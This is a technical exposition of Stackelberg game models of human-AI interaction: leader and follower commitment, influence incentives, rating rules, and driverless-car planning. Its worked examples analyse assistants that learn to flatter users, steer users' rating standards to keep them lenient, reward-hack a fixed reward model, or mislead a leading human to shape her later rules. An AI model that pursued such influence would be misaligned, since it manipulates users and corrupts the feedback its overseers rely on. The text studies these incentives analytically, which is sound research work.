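# AI-led and human-led Stackelberg models of human-AI interaction

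## Leaders, followers and influence: the basic concepts

A Stackelberg model describes two parties whose decisions affect each other's results. The leader commits to a course of action first. The follower learns of the commitment, takes it as given and responds as well as it can. The model is named after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, who published it in the 1930s. In the standard example, two firms compete on quantity, and the firm that can fix its output first may gain a good deal by doing so.

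Researchers also use the Stackelberg model for interactions between people and AI systems, where they have to decide who leads. The AI can commit first and optimise against the person's predicted reaction, or the person can commit first to a way of teaching or giving feedback, and the AI adapts to that. The choice bears on safety because it may affect when the AI's objective rewards changing the person's behaviour. That may depend less on who is called the leader than on which human reactions the AI's optimisation takes into account.

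### A user who rates her assistant

Suppose a user marks each of an AI assistant's answers with a thumb up or down. The developer trains the assistant to earn good ratings, and the user rates because she wants better answers in future. The assistant's score depends on how strict she is and what she notices. How training uses those ratings then affects the answers she gets next month.

To turn this into a game, a modeller names the players, lists the choices open to each, and assigns each a numerical payoff for every combination of choices. A choice can be a single action (one answer, one rating) or a policy, which is a rule for picking actions. The user's payoff measures how well the answers serve her. The assistant's payoff is whatever quantity its training or planning maximises, so calling it a player doesn't imply that it has wishes or intentions. Below, $a$ is the AI's choice and $h$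 is the human's, and the players' payoffs are $u_A(a,h)$ and $u_H(a,h)$.

A player's best response is the choice that gives it the most, given what the other player does. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a long survey of that field, defines it for policies: the policy with the highest expected return against the fixed policies of everyone else. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of choices that are best responses to each other, so that neither player gains by changing its own choice alone:

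$$a^* \in \arg\max_a u_A(a,h^*), \qquad h^* \in \arg\max_h u_H(a^*,h).$$

In the first condition, the human's choice $h^*$ stays fixed while the AI's options vary. A developer who checks this condition asks whether other answers would score better with this user, taking the way she now rates as given.

### The leader's problem

In a Stackelberg equilibrium the follower's choice moves. The leader compares its options by what each is worth after the follower has replied, and the equilibrium consists of the leader's best commitment together with that reply. With the AI as leader, the problem has two levels:

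$$\max_a \; u_A\big(a, h(a)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad h(a) \in \arg\max_h u_H(a,h).$$

The inner level is the human's problem, which the modeller solves for every $a$ the AI might commit to. At the outer level, the modeller searches over $a$, with the human's reply $h(a)$ changing as $a$ changes. Swapping the players gives the human-led version. Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden (2023) write that version in the same nested form in *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria*, with costs to minimise instead of payoffs to maximise.

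A follower may have two equally good replies. Letchford (2013), in *Computational Aspects of Stackelberg Games*, follows the usual convention that the follower then picks the one the leader prefers, which guarantees that an optimal commitment exists. This is a little optimistic for a human follower, since a person who is indifferent has no reason to choose the reply the AI prefers. The leader can usually break the tie by giving up a little payoff.

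A small game from Joshua Letchford and Vincent Conitzer shows why a player would want to lead. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge, 2024) uses it to illustrate commitment. The leader picks a row and the follower picks a column. Each cell lists the leader's payoff, then the follower's.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |

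Suppose first that neither player can commit. Top gives the leader a higher payoff than Bottom in either column (2 against 1, 4 against 3), so Top strictly dominates Bottom and the leader plays it. The follower can work this out and picks Left, which yields 1 instead of 0. Top and Left form the only Nash equilibrium, and the leader gets 2.

Now the leader commits to Bottom, the dominated action. The follower's best response is Right, which gives it 2 instead of 0, and the leader gets 3. Bottom still gives the leader 1 less than Top in each column, so the leader gains only because the follower switches from Left to Right. In this case the follower also gains, from 1 to 2.

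The leader can do better still by committing to play Top with probability $p$ and Bottom otherwise. Left is then worth $p$ to the follower and Right is worth $2(1-p)$, so Right remains a best response up to $p = 2/3$. While the follower plays Right, the leader expects $4p + 3(1-p) = 3 + p$. The leader's best commitment is therefore $p = 2/3$, which gives it an expected payoff of about 3.67, the same figure Mishra and colleagues reach. The plain commitment to Bottom helped both players, but under this one the follower expects only 2/3, less than the 1 it had in the Nash equilibrium.

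Randomising helps the leader only if the follower knows the odds but not the outcome of the draw. Conitzer (2016) explains in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* that if the leader tossed its coin first and then showed the resulting row, the follower would simply reply to that row. The leader would then gain nothing by randomising. Letchford describes a real case at Los Angeles International Airport, where a system has scheduled vehicle checkpoints and dog patrols since 2007 on the assumption that an attacker can learn the pattern of patrols but not the roster for a given day.

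Leading with a fixed action can also hurt the leader. In Rock-Paper-Scissors, a player who commits to Rock and lets the other player know will lose. If the leader instead commits to playing each action with a set probability, the best such commitment never leaves the leader worse off than a Nash equilibrium would, roughly because the leader can always commit to its own part of that equilibrium.

Sometimes the order of commitment only determines which of several equilibria of the simultaneous game is played. In another of Letchford's examples, Up and Left pay the row player 1 and the column player 2, Down and Right pay them 2 and 1, and the remaining cells pay nothing. Both pairs are Nash equilibria, and the theory of simultaneous play gives no reason to expect one over the other. The result is Down and Right if the row player commits first, and Up and Left if the column player does.

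### What a commitment needs

The follower must see the commitment and believe it, and the leader must keep it. All three conditions do work in the game above.

A commitment works only if the follower can see it. If the leader binds itself to Bottom in secret, the follower still expects Top and plays Left, and the leader gets 1, its lowest payoff in the table. (The paper's running text gives 2, but its payoffs make it 1.) The follower must also believe the commitment, so the leader must be unable to take it back. If the leader only announces Bottom, it can raise its payoff from 3 to 4 by switching to Top once the follower has settled on Right. As Conitzer points out for a game with the same structure, the leader would always do better to back out and play the dominant action. The follower foresees this and ignores the announcement.

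People and AI systems meet these conditions unevenly. A deployed assistant with fixed weights is rather well committed to its policy, at least until the next update, but a user cannot inspect that policy and has to infer it from the answers she gets. The user can tell the developer exactly how she intends to rate answers, but she can then grow tired and approve everything. Letchford reviews security research on a similar problem, in which attackers' surveillance fails. If it fails completely, the players are back in the simultaneous game, where the advantage of leading may vanish.

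### Committing to an action or to a rule

So far the leader has fixed one row, or the odds on the rows, whatever the follower does. That is an action commitment. A rule commitment fixes how the leader will react to what the follower does, and it can be far more powerful. Chasnov and colleagues treat it under the name "reverse Stackelberg". In terms of payoffs, an AI that leads in this way announces a rule $\pi$ from human actions to AI actions. The human picks the action that serves her best under the rule, and the AI's problem is to find the best rule to announce:

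$$r(\pi) \in \arg\max_h u_H\big(\pi(h),h\big), \qquad \max_\pi \; u_A\big(\pi(r(\pi)),\, r(\pi)\big).$$

In the two-by-two game, if the leader commits to answer Right with Top and Left with Bottom, the follower gets 0 either way. If the leader changes this rule to answer Right with Bottom one time in a hundred, the follower expects 0.02 from Right and still 0 from Left. The follower picks Right because it is the better option, but gains very little, while the leader expects 3.99, almost the largest payoff in the table. Chasnov and colleagues note that in problems called incentive-controllable, the leader's optimal rule produces exactly the outcome the leader would choose if it controlled both players.

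The rule depends on the leader's threat to answer Left with Bottom. Carrying out the threat would lower the leader's payoff by 1, and a follower who doubts that the leader would do so will play Left and get Top. The follower's belief therefore matters even more here than with an action commitment, although the leader may never have to carry out the threat.

In the example, committing first is also different from acting first. The follower chooses its column before the leader chooses a row, yet the leader committed first. A player who acts first but unseen is not a leader in the strategic sense. With the rated assistant, the answer always comes before the rating, but this does not settle who leads, and the clicks on the screen could look the same either way. If the user decides in advance on a rule of marking down every answer that lacks a source, and training then adapts to her, she has committed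 first. If the developer freezes the assistant for half a year and users learn how to get good answers out of it, the AI has committed first.

### Influence, and the need for a baseline

An AI influences a person when her behaviour, feedback or preferences differ from what they would have been under some baseline. An objective has an *influence incentive* when every optimal policy for it changes one of those three relative to that baseline. The incentive depends on what the objective rewards, and it doesn't require the system to intend anything or the change to be bad for the person. For example, an assistant that corrects a user's mistaken belief about a medicine influences her, and most people would welcome the correction.

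Both notions depend on the baseline, because "changed" is a comparison. Suppose the AI is the row player and can commit only to a single row. Its only optimal commitment is Bottom, and the human replies with Right. If the baseline is the Nash equilibrium, where she plays Left, the objective has an influence incentive. If the baseline is last year's version of the system, which already played Bottom, she was already playing Right and there is no influence incentive, even though the payoffs and behaviour are the same in both cases. Natural baselines for an assistant include what the user would do with no assistant, what she did before she started using it, and what she would do with an assistant whose training ignored her ratings. The choice among them can change the conclusion about the same product.

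The word "every" also matters. If the AI's payoff for Bottom and Right falls from 3 to 2, committing to Top or to Bottom yields the same 2. One optimal policy, committing to Top, leaves the human at Left, so there is no influence incentive relative to the Nash baseline. The AI may still commit to Bottom and move her, since that policy is also optimal.

It also helps to specify whether an assistant has changed only a user's ratings or also her rule for rating. If she approves accurate answers and rejects inaccurate ones, a more accurate assistant will get more thumbs up from her without changing that rule. If months of flattering answers make her less strict, her rule has changed. Both count as influence under the definition, but most of the disputes worth having are about changes to the rule.

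### The two formulations

In the AI-led formulation, the AI commits first and the human best responds. The modeller needs to predict how the human will react to each option, and the AI picks the option with the highest payoff given that reaction. A driverless car that plans a merge by predicting which drivers will brake for it works this way. So would an assistant whose developer chose its policy using a model of how users' habits and standards shift in response. Because the AI accounts for the human's reaction when it optimises, any payoff that depends on her behaviour can give it an incentive to change that behaviour.

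In the human-led formulation, the human commits first and the AI best responds. She chooses how to demonstrate, correct or rate, anticipating how the AI will interpret it, and the AI takes her choice as given. Assistance games, in which human and AI share one reward function that only the human knows, are often analysed in this order. The AI does not choose her way of teaching, but it can still influence her actions, because she may commit to a rule for reacting to what it does. Suppose the human is the column player in the two-by-two game and commits to answering Top with Left and Bottom with Right. The AI, now the follower, gets 2 from Top and 3 from Bottom, so it plays Bottom. The pair of actions is the same as when the AI led with Bottom, and the AI picks Bottom for the same reason, which is that it moves her from Left to Right. If she had committed to Left regardless of what the AI did,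 the AI would have played Top, because it could not have changed her action.

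## How the order of commitment puts influence into the AI's objective

In the last version of the two-by-two game, the human committed first and the AI still played Bottom, because Bottom moved her from Left to Right. If the choices are numbers that can change a little at a time, we can use calculus to find how strong the AI's incentive to move her is and what it depends on, which a payoff table doesn't show.

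### The influence term

Take an AI that treats the human's choice $h$ as fixed. A small increase in $a$ changes its payoff at the rate $\partial u_A/\partial a$, and the AI adjusts $a$ until no small change pays. An AI that leads maximises $u_A(a,h(a))$ instead, where $h(a)$ is the human's best response. By the chain rule, its payoff changes at the rate

$$\frac{d}{da}\,u_A\big(a,h(a)\big) \;=\; \frac{\partial u_A}{\partial a} \;+\; \frac{\partial u_A}{\partial h}\; h'(a).$$

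The last product is the *influence term*. It multiplies what the AI gains when the human's choice rises by one unit by how far her choice moves when $a$ rises by one unit. Fiez, Chasnov and Ratliff (2019), in *Convergence of Learning Dynamics in Stackelberg Games*, base the leader's learning rule on this derivative, written for costs instead of payoffs. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, a reference work that translates between game theory and reinforcement learning, identifies the influence term as what distinguishes a leader from a player who moves simultaneously.

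The slope $h'(a)$ comes from the human's own problem. At her best response, $\partial u_H/\partial h = 0$. When $a$ changes, $h$ has to change with it to keep that derivative at zero, and working out by how much gives

$$h'(a) \;=\; -\,\frac{\partial^2 u_H/\partial h\,\partial a}{\partial^2 u_H/\partial h^2}.$$

The numerator measures how much the AI's choice changes what the person gains from raising $h$. The denominator measures how quickly her payoff falls on either side of her best choice, so she moves less when the fall is steep. The formula applies only if the denominator is nonzero and her best response varies smoothly, so it doesn't cover the two-by-two game, where she jumps from one column to the other.

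The influence term is zero if the AI's payoff does not depend on what the human does, as with an assistant that its developer scores only on a fixed set of exam questions. It is also zero if she does not react to the AI, or if a small change in her action at her best response would have no first-order effect on the AI's payoff. This last condition holds when the two payoffs are identical, since then $\partial u_A/\partial h = \partial u_H/\partial h = 0$ at her best response, and when they are exactly opposed, since then $\partial u_A/\partial h = -\,\partial u_H/\partial h = 0$. So against a human who best responds, the term matters when interests overlap only in part, which is probably the usual situation between a company's product and its user.

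When payoffs are opposed, this agrees with a standard result that Garrido-Merchán cites, which is that the order of commitment doesn't matter in zero-sum games if the players can randomise. Fiez and colleagues add, however, that in smooth zero-sum games the follower's reaction still enters the second derivative, so some points are Stackelberg equilibria but not Nash equilibria.

When the influence term is zero, the human can still move along $h(a)$ as $a$ changes, but the AI gains nothing at the margin from this.

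### Flattery and ratings

Suppose an assistant chooses an amount of flattery $a \ge 0$ and a user chooses a rating $h$, with payoffs

$$u_A = h - \tfrac12 a^2, \qquad u_H = -\tfrac12 (h-a)^2 - a.$$

The assistant gains from a higher rating, but flattery directly reduces its payoff, say by crowding out content that also counts towards its score. The user dislikes giving a rating that differs from how the answer made her feel, and each unit of flattery raises that feeling by one unit. Each unit also directly reduces her payoff by one, because it leaves her with a less accurate picture of her own work.

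If the assistant takes the rating as fixed, the gradient of its payoff is $-a$. Any flattery then only lowers its payoff, so it picks $a=0$. The user's best response to any $a$ is $h=a$, so her rating is also 0, and both payoffs are 0.

If the assistant leads, $\partial u_A/\partial h = 1$ and $h'(a) = 1$, so the influence term is 1 and the full gradient is $1-a$. The assistant flatters up to $a=1$ and the user rates the answer 1, which gives the assistant a payoff of 1/2 and the user a payoff of −1. The user's loss comes entirely from the $-a$ term in her payoff. That term doesn't contain $h$, so it doesn't affect her best rating, and the rating therefore doesn't reflect the harm that flattery does her.

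If the user instead commits to a number first, the assistant cannot change it, so it picks $a=0$ whatever the number is. Her best number is then 0, and both players are back at zero.

She could also commit to a rule $h=ka$, which promises $k$ units of rating per unit of flattery. The assistant then maximises $ka - \tfrac12 a^2$ and picks $a=k$ for any $k \ge 0$. Her rating is $k^2$ and her payoff is $-\tfrac12(k^2-k)^2 - k$.

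| Who commits first, and to what | Flattery $a$ | Rating $h$ | AI's payoff | User's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (simultaneous choice) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| AI, to an amount of flattery | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | −1 |
| User, to a number | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| User, to the rule $h=a$ ($k=1$) | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | −1 |
| User, to the rule $h=a/2$ ($k=1/2$) | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | −17/32 |
| User, to the rule $h=0$ ($k=0$) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

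With $k=1$ the user leads and gets the same result as when the assistant led, down to the last digit. Halving the slope halves the flattery. She still loses 1/2 from the flattery itself, plus 1/32 from rating lower than she feels. Her best rule is $k=0$, and no other rule can beat it, because neither part of her payoff can be positive. (A negative $k$, which marks flattery down, does equally well, since the assistant then doesn't flatter at all.)

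The rule $k=0$ is hard to keep only when the assistant flatters her, because otherwise she would give a rating of zero anyway. Suppose the assistant tries some flattery during training, say $a=0.2$. Holding her rating at zero then lowers her utility by 0.02, on top of the 0.2 she loses from the flattery whatever rating she gives. If she instead rates as she feels whenever this happens, the training data show a slope of 1, so she has in effect committed to that slope.

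The influence term appears even if the assistant anticipates only part of the user's reaction. Garrido-Merchán describes a multi-agent learning method, *learning with opponent-learning awareness*, in which a player anticipates one learning step by the other player and differentiates through it. If the user moves a fraction $\eta$ of the way from her current rating towards her best response, the influence term is $\eta$ instead of 1, and the assistant settles at $a=\eta$. With $\eta=0.1$, for example, it flatters her a tenth as much as it would if it anticipated her full reaction. This kind of foresight can also benefit both sides. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, learners without it drift into mutual defection, while learners with it can reach cooperation because each accounts for how its actions affect what the other learns.

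The assistant does better by leading in this example, but players don't always prefer to lead. Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021) model both orders of play in *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?*, where a decision-maker deploys a predictive model and people adjust their data in response to it. If the model is a logistic regression and people can change their features but not their true labels, both sides prefer the outcome when the people lead.

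### Leading with one's own reactions

The match between the second and fourth rows of the table is no accident of the numbers. Let the human commit to any rule $\rho$, so that the AI's choice $a$ brings the response $\rho(a)$. An AI that best responds to this commitment solves

$$\max_a \; u_A\big(a,\rho(a)\big).$$

An AI that leads solves $\max_a u_A(a,h(a))$. If the human instead commits to her own reaction rule, then $\rho(a)=h(a)$ for every $a$, so the AI maximises the same function over the same choices. The two problems therefore have the same solutions, values and gradients, including the influence term. The argument does not require smoothness, so it also covers the two-by-two game.

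The only difference is that a committed rule need not break ties in the AI's favour. If the human's rule in the two-by-two game is to play Left when she is indifferent, the AI has to play Top slightly less than two-thirds of the time. Its payoff can then get arbitrarily close to 3.67 but not reach it.

Chasnov and colleagues study a case with the roles reversed. A human and a machine each choose a number, and each tries to minimize a quadratic cost. If the machine holds its number at −0.2, the human's best choice is also −0.2, which is the Nash equilibrium. If the machine instead plays its best-response rule, which here is to copy the human's number, the human's best choice is 0.2. This is the human-led Stackelberg equilibrium, and it lowers her cost from 0.144 to 0.08 while the machine's stays at 0.02. The human gets the leader's result even though the machine commits first, because the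 machine commits to responding optimally to her choice. Results from experiments with people were close to both predictions.

How much a person gains from leading therefore depends on the rule she picks. *A No-Regret Framework for Adaptive Incentive Design* (2026) traces the study of such rules to control theorists around Yu-Chi Ho. *Incentive Design and Utility Learning via Energy Disaggregation* (2013) states the design problem as finding a rule under which the follower chooses its part of the leader's most preferred outcome.

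For the user who rates flattery, the best outcome is $a=0$ and $h=0$. A rule with $\rho(0)=0$ achieves it whenever $\rho(a) \le \tfrac12 a^2$ for every $a$, because the assistant then never gains more in rating from flattery than it loses by flattering. Ignoring flattery and marking it down both keep the rating below that limit for every $a>0$. Rating as she feels exceeds the limit for every amount of flattery below 2. So leading removes the incentive to flatter only if her rule doesn't make flattery worthwhile for the assistant. Causal diagrams can show the same distinction by giving a player's whole rule its own node.

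The assistant learns nothing from a rating that never changes. Suppose the assistant also chooses a level of accuracy $q$ at a cost of $\tfrac12 q^2$, and the user commits to $h = ka + mq$. The assistant then picks $a=k$ and $q=m$, so the user would like a large $m$ and $k=0$, but she can use that rule only if she can tell accuracy from flattery. If she perceives only how good the answer feels, $a+q$, her rule has to weight the two equally, and she gets a unit of flattery with every unit of accuracy. Being the leader does not remove this limit, because it does not change what she can observe.

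### A user who leads and still loses

Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, analyses users who lead but cannot fully control their own reactions. A deliberate part of a user's mind decides whether to open an item, while an impulsive part decides how long she stays. A recommendation algorithm tries to maximise the time people spend on what it suggests. Each user commits to a probability of opening each kind of content, and the algorithm best responds to that strategy.

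One kind of item is more tempting to everyone, and so holds people longer, but some users get more value from the other kind. If such a user always opens whatever appears, the algorithm gets more of her time by recommending the tempting item, so she has to refuse it often enough to change that. Suppose she spends an average of ten minutes on a tempting item when she opens it, and four on a valuable one. If she always opens the valuable one, she must open the tempting one less than 40 percent of the time for the valuable one to become the better recommendation for the algorithm's objective. Each time she refuses, she gives up whatever enjoyment the tempting item would have given her, and the better recommendations come only later.

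Shirali finds a critical horizon for each type of user. A user who plans further ahead than this can steer the algorithm towards her interests. For a user who doesn't, the best strategy as leader serves the algorithm's objective, and Shirali describes her as aligned to the algorithm even though she leads the game. The user commits to whether she opens an item but not to how long she then stays, and the algorithm benefits from the part she cannot commit to. A small costly signal, such as an extra click that means "not this", shortens the critical horizon considerably, because it lets the user show her dislike without giving up the item.

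### Commitments that nobody announced

People can commit to a reaction rule without deciding to. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way to train language models, developers collect people's comparisons of answers, fit a reward model that predicts which answers people will prefer, and train the assistant to score well on it. In Garrido-Merchán's account, the designer who fixes the reward model is the leader and the process that trains the assistant is the follower. Reward hacking, in which the assistant finds high-scoring answers that nobody wanted, is on this account the ordinary response of a follower to a badly written commitment.

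The reward model is an estimate of $\rho$, that is, of how ratings vary with answers, and it stays fixed while the assistant trains against it. If raters gave flattering answers somewhat better marks, the model includes that slope $k$, and the assistant learns to flatter in proportion to it. Developers usually add a penalty for straying from an earlier version of the assistant. In the flattery example, if the earlier version didn't flatter, a quadratic penalty of weight $c$ lowers the assistant's choice from $k$ to $k/(1+c)$, which reduces the flattery but doesn't remove it.

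A person who simply learns from experience also commits herself. In *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019) consider a game that two players repeat many times. One player uses a *no-regret* method, meaning that over time its average payoff is nearly as good as that of the best single action in hindsight, and the other player knows this. Deng and colleagues prove that if none of the learner's actions is weakly dominated, the other player can earn as close as it likes to its Stackelberg leader payoff per round.

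The two-by-two game illustrates the proof. Suppose the AI plays Top with probability 0.65 in every round, slightly below the two-thirds that would leave the human indifferent. Her expected payoff is then 0.70 from Right and 0.65 from Left, so she loses 0.05 on average in each round she plays Left. Because she is a no-regret learner, the share of rounds in which she plays Left must shrink toward zero, and the AI earns about 3.65 per round. She learns to play Right from the payoffs she experiences, without being told the AI's policy or inspecting it.

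Some learners do even worse. Many standard methods favour whichever action has the best record so far, and when such a learner has three or more actions, there are games in which the other player can earn more than a Stackelberg leader would. A stricter method, which guarantees *no swap regret*, caps the other player at the leader's payoff. No swap regret means that the learner could not have gained noticeably by replacing every use of one action with some other action. A learner with only two actions, like the human in the two-by-two game, has this protection automatically. However, the best way to exploit a learner may be hard to compute. A computer can efficiently find the leader's payoff in a single round from the payoff table, but *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (2026) proves hardness results for planning a whole course of play against a given learner.

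The theorem also applies to a person who faces a learning AI. If the assistant is the no-regret learner and the user knows it, she can secure the payoff she would get as the leader.

### When the rule itself can move

So far the user's rule has stayed fixed once chosen, but her standards may slip as she gets used to flattery. Suppose $k$ starts at $1/2$ and rises by $1/4$ for each unit of flattery $a$ in the current version of the assistant, so that $k = \tfrac12 + \tfrac14 a$.

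A developer who periodically retrains the assistant, each time treating the user's current rule as fixed, sets $a=k$ at every round. The assistant's flattery starts at 0, rises to 0.5, then 0.625, then about 0.656, and settles at 2/3. *How to Learn when Data Reacts to Your Model* (2021) describes the general form of this retraining, in which the modeller observes the data that result from the current model, treats them as fixed and updates the model. A model that is optimal for the data it brings about is called *performatively stable*. In the example, the user's standards have slipped from 1/2 to 2/3, although the assistant's objective did not reward the slippage at any round.

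An assistant trained to allow for the slippage would maximise $(\tfrac12+\tfrac14 a)\,a - \tfrac12 a^2$ and choose $a=1$. That is more flattery than her current standards justify, since her $k$ is only 3/4 at $a=1$, but the assistant accepts the excess because it keeps her lenient. Its payoff rises only slightly, from 2/9 at the stable point to 1/4, while the user faces 50% more flattery.

*Performative Prediction* (2023) gives a general way to separate the two cases. Adapted to payoffs, and with $h_0$ for the human's behaviour before the AI changes anything, it is

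$$u_A\big(a,h(a)\big) = u_A(a,h_0) + \Big[u_A\big(a,h(a)\big) - u_A(a,h_0)\Big].$$

The first part is *learning*, doing well given how people behave now. The bracketed part is *steering*, the gain from changing how they behave. When $a$ moves slightly from the current point, the bracketed part changes at the rate given by the influence term.

Which of the two a developer optimises depends on ordinary engineering choices. *Performative Power* (2022) compares training a recommender on historical data, which treats the population as given, with choosing it through randomised experiments, A/B tests or an explicit model of how people react. The last three methods take the model's effect on people into account. A company that tests two versions of an assistant on real users for three months and keeps the one with better ratings at the end is selecting partly for steering, even if nobody there has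 modelled a user. A one-afternoon test would measure how ratings respond to answers but miss most of the gradual decline in users' standards.

The follower in a human-led model can also acquire an incentive to influence the leader. Güçlü, Bose and Başar (2026), in *Learning under Bounded Manipulation for Quadratic Incentive Design*, study a leader and a follower whose efforts should add up to a target $\zeta$. Each bears a cost for their own effort, and the leader also bears a cost for the follower's. If $\zeta=1$ and the leader's cost puts a weight of 2 on each of the two efforts, a leader who knows the target can commit to contributing $3/8$ minus half of the follower's contribution. The follower's best reply is to contribute $1/4$, so she contributes $1/4$ too, and her cost is $1/2$, the lowest she could achieve even if she controlled both efforts directly.

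Now suppose only the follower knows $\zeta$, and the leader estimates it from noisy observations of his actions. He would like her to overestimate it. If she believed the target was 8/3, under her rule she would contribute a full unit and he would contribute nothing. His cost would fall from about 0.31 to zero, and hers would rise from 1/2 to 2. A follower who cares only about the current round has no reason to mislead her, but one who looks ahead may distort his actions now to change the rule she uses later.

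Güçlü and colleagues measure how much the leader loses from this over $T$ rounds, compared with what she would lose if she knew the target. If the follower doesn't manipulate, the best she can guarantee is a loss that grows only with the logarithm of $T$. If his budget for manipulation is larger than that, her guaranteed loss grows in step with the budget and may grow in proportion to $T$. They also construct a case in which a little manipulation helps the leader by offsetting a bias in her estimates. An AI in the follower's place would influence the human who leads it because its optimisation extends to her next commitment.

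### When both have the same payoff

Finally, suppose the AI and the human share one payoff $u(a,h)$. If the AI leads, the payoff is $\max_a \max_h u(a,h)$, and if the human leads, it is $\max_h \max_a u(a,h)$. Both equal the maximum of $u$ over all pairs $(a,h)$, so the payoff is the same whoever leads.

Simultaneous choice offers no such guarantee. *Bi-level Actor-Critic for Multi-agent Coordination* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2019) includes a small table that shows this. In this example, the AI chooses the row, the human chooses the column, and each cell gives the payoff both receive.

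| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 15 | 10 | 0 |
| **B** | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| **C** | 0 | 0 | 30 |

A and X form a Nash equilibrium with a payoff of 15, and C and Z form another with a payoff of 30. B and Y also form one, with a payoff of 10, because neither player gains by switching alone, though Zhang and colleagues don't list it. If the AI leads, it compares 15 for A, 10 for B and 30 for C, and commits to C. If the human leads, she commits to Z by the same reasoning.

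Relative to a baseline of A and X, the AI-led objective has an influence incentive because its only optimal commitment moves the human from X to Z. She gains 15 from the change. Zhang and colleagues also drew random ten-by-ten games in which the players' payoffs agreed to varying degrees. When agreement was high, both the leader and follower did better in the Stackelberg equilibrium than in the average Nash equilibrium, even if their payoffs weren't identical.

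With a shared payoff, then, the order of commitment can matter only if an assumption behind the two maximisations fails or the maximum isn't unique. If two cells tied for the maximum at 30, the AI might choose one when it led, and the human might choose the other when she led. The payoff would be the same either way, but her action would be different.

The human's limited rationality has larger effects. Suppose she always answers A with X but answers C with Z only with probability $q$, picking X or Y otherwise. Committing to C then gives the AI an expected payoff of $30q$, so when $q$ is below one-half it commits to A and both get 15. If the human could lead instead and knew the payoff table, she would commit to Z, and a reliable AI would answer with C.

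The influence term also returns when the human has false beliefs. It vanished for shared payoffs because she was already choosing her best response, but a false belief keeps her from doing so. Suppose the right dose of a medicine is 1 and the shared payoff is $-\tfrac12(h-1)^2 - \tfrac12 a^2$, where $h$ is the dose she takes and $a$ is the AI's effort to correct her belief. She initially believes the right dose is 0, and $a$ units of correction move both her belief and her dose to $a$. An AI that takes her dose as fixed makes no effort, and the loss is 1/2. If the AI accounts for her reaction, the influence term is $1-h$, which is positive while she is below the right dose. The AI then chooses $a=1/2$, and the loss falls to 1/4. The term has the same form as in the flattery example, but here it leads the AI to move her towards what she would want if she knew the facts.

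Several research projects build AI systems for situations like this. *Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) trains agents on recordings of people working together rather badly. None of the recordings shows one person successfully influencing another, but by combining pieces of what people did, the agents learn to steer their human partners to better performance, even on new tasks. In *More Than Irrational* (2025), an assistant estimates a person's cognitive limits from her behaviour and uses them to predict her biased beliefs and next actions. The model can penalize the assistant for intervening but not for staying quiet. The robot in *MindHelper* (2026) keeps silent about a person's false belief until the belief gets in the way. In one example, a man is wrong about where an apple is, and the robot fetches it from the refrigerator only after he looks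 for it and cannot find it.

All of this relies on the AI being right about the shared payoff. *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games* (2021) studies an AI that must infer that payoff from the behaviour of a partner who may act suboptimally, and notes that earlier work on such partners assumed the AI already knew it. The medicine example illustrates how much error is tolerable. If the AI believes the right dose is $t$ when it is really 1, it moves her to $t/2$, and the true loss is $\tfrac14 t^2 - \tfrac12 t + \tfrac12$. This is less than the 1/2 she would lose without help when $t$ is between 0 and 2. At $t=3$ the loss is 1.25, and she would have been much better off with an AI that took her dose as given.

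## The AI leads: planning on a predicted human reaction

An AI that leads needs a model of the person's payoff, and the medicine example showed that a wrong model can leave her worse off than no help. Much of the practical work on this problem involves driverless cars, because a car that merges or crosses a junction depends on what other drivers do next. Researchers learn a driver's payoff from recorded driving, plan the car's actions using the driver's predicted reaction, and test the plans on people.

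Planners for driverless cars traditionally predict where other cars will go and then stay out of their way. This tends to make a car overly cautious and hard for other drivers to understand. In dense traffic it can wait a long time for a gap, because its predictions don't allow for the chance that another driver will make room if it starts to move over. *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions* (Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues, 2016) presents a planner that accounts for such reactions.

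### From recorded driving to a plan

The state of the road, $x$, consists of the position, heading and speed of both cars. In this section, $a$ and $h$ are usually short plans, each a sequence of steering and acceleration commands for the next $N$ time steps. The payoffs $u_A(x,a,h)$ and $u_H(x,a,h)$ are the sums of the rewards over those steps.

In the full game, each party plans against the other's plan, and neither knows the other's payoff. Sadigh (2017), in *Safe and Interactive Autonomy*, avoids solving this game because it is intractable, especially when states and actions are continuous, and because people tend not to play Nash equilibria in everyday tasks. *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action* (2017) makes a similar case for approximations, which may match human behavior better and let a robot compute its actions in close to real time. The approximation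 is the AI-led formulation, in which the driver responds to the car's plan but doesn't try to influence the car.

The planner first needs $u_H$. Sadigh and colleagues write the driver's reward at each step as a weighted sum of features, $w^\top\phi(x,a,h)$. Sadigh (2020), in *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles*, mentions distances to the road's edges, to lane boundaries and to other cars as examples. The weights $w$ come from people's driving in a simulator, by way of *inverse reinforcement learning*, which works back from behaviour to a reward that would explain it. The method assumes that drivers are noisy but choose better plans exponentially more often,

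$$P(h\mid x,a,w)\;\propto\;\exp\big(u_H(x,a,h)\big),$$

and it looks for the weights that make the recorded driving most likely.

With the weights in hand, the planner can predict a response to any candidate plan and search for the plan with the best predicted outcome:

$$a^*=\arg\max_a\,u_A\big(x,a,h^*(x,a)\big),\qquad h^*(x,a)=\arg\max_h\,u_H(x,a,h).$$

The noise has dropped out at this point, since the planner uses only the driver's single best plan.

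Trying every plan would take far too long, so the planner follows the gradient of $u_A$, including the influence term. For that it needs to know how $h^*$ shifts with $a$, which the earlier slope formula gives in matrix form:

$$\frac{\partial h^*}{\partial a}=-\left[\frac{\partial^2 u_H}{\partial h^2}\right]^{-1}\frac{\partial^2 u_H}{\partial h\,\partial a}.$$

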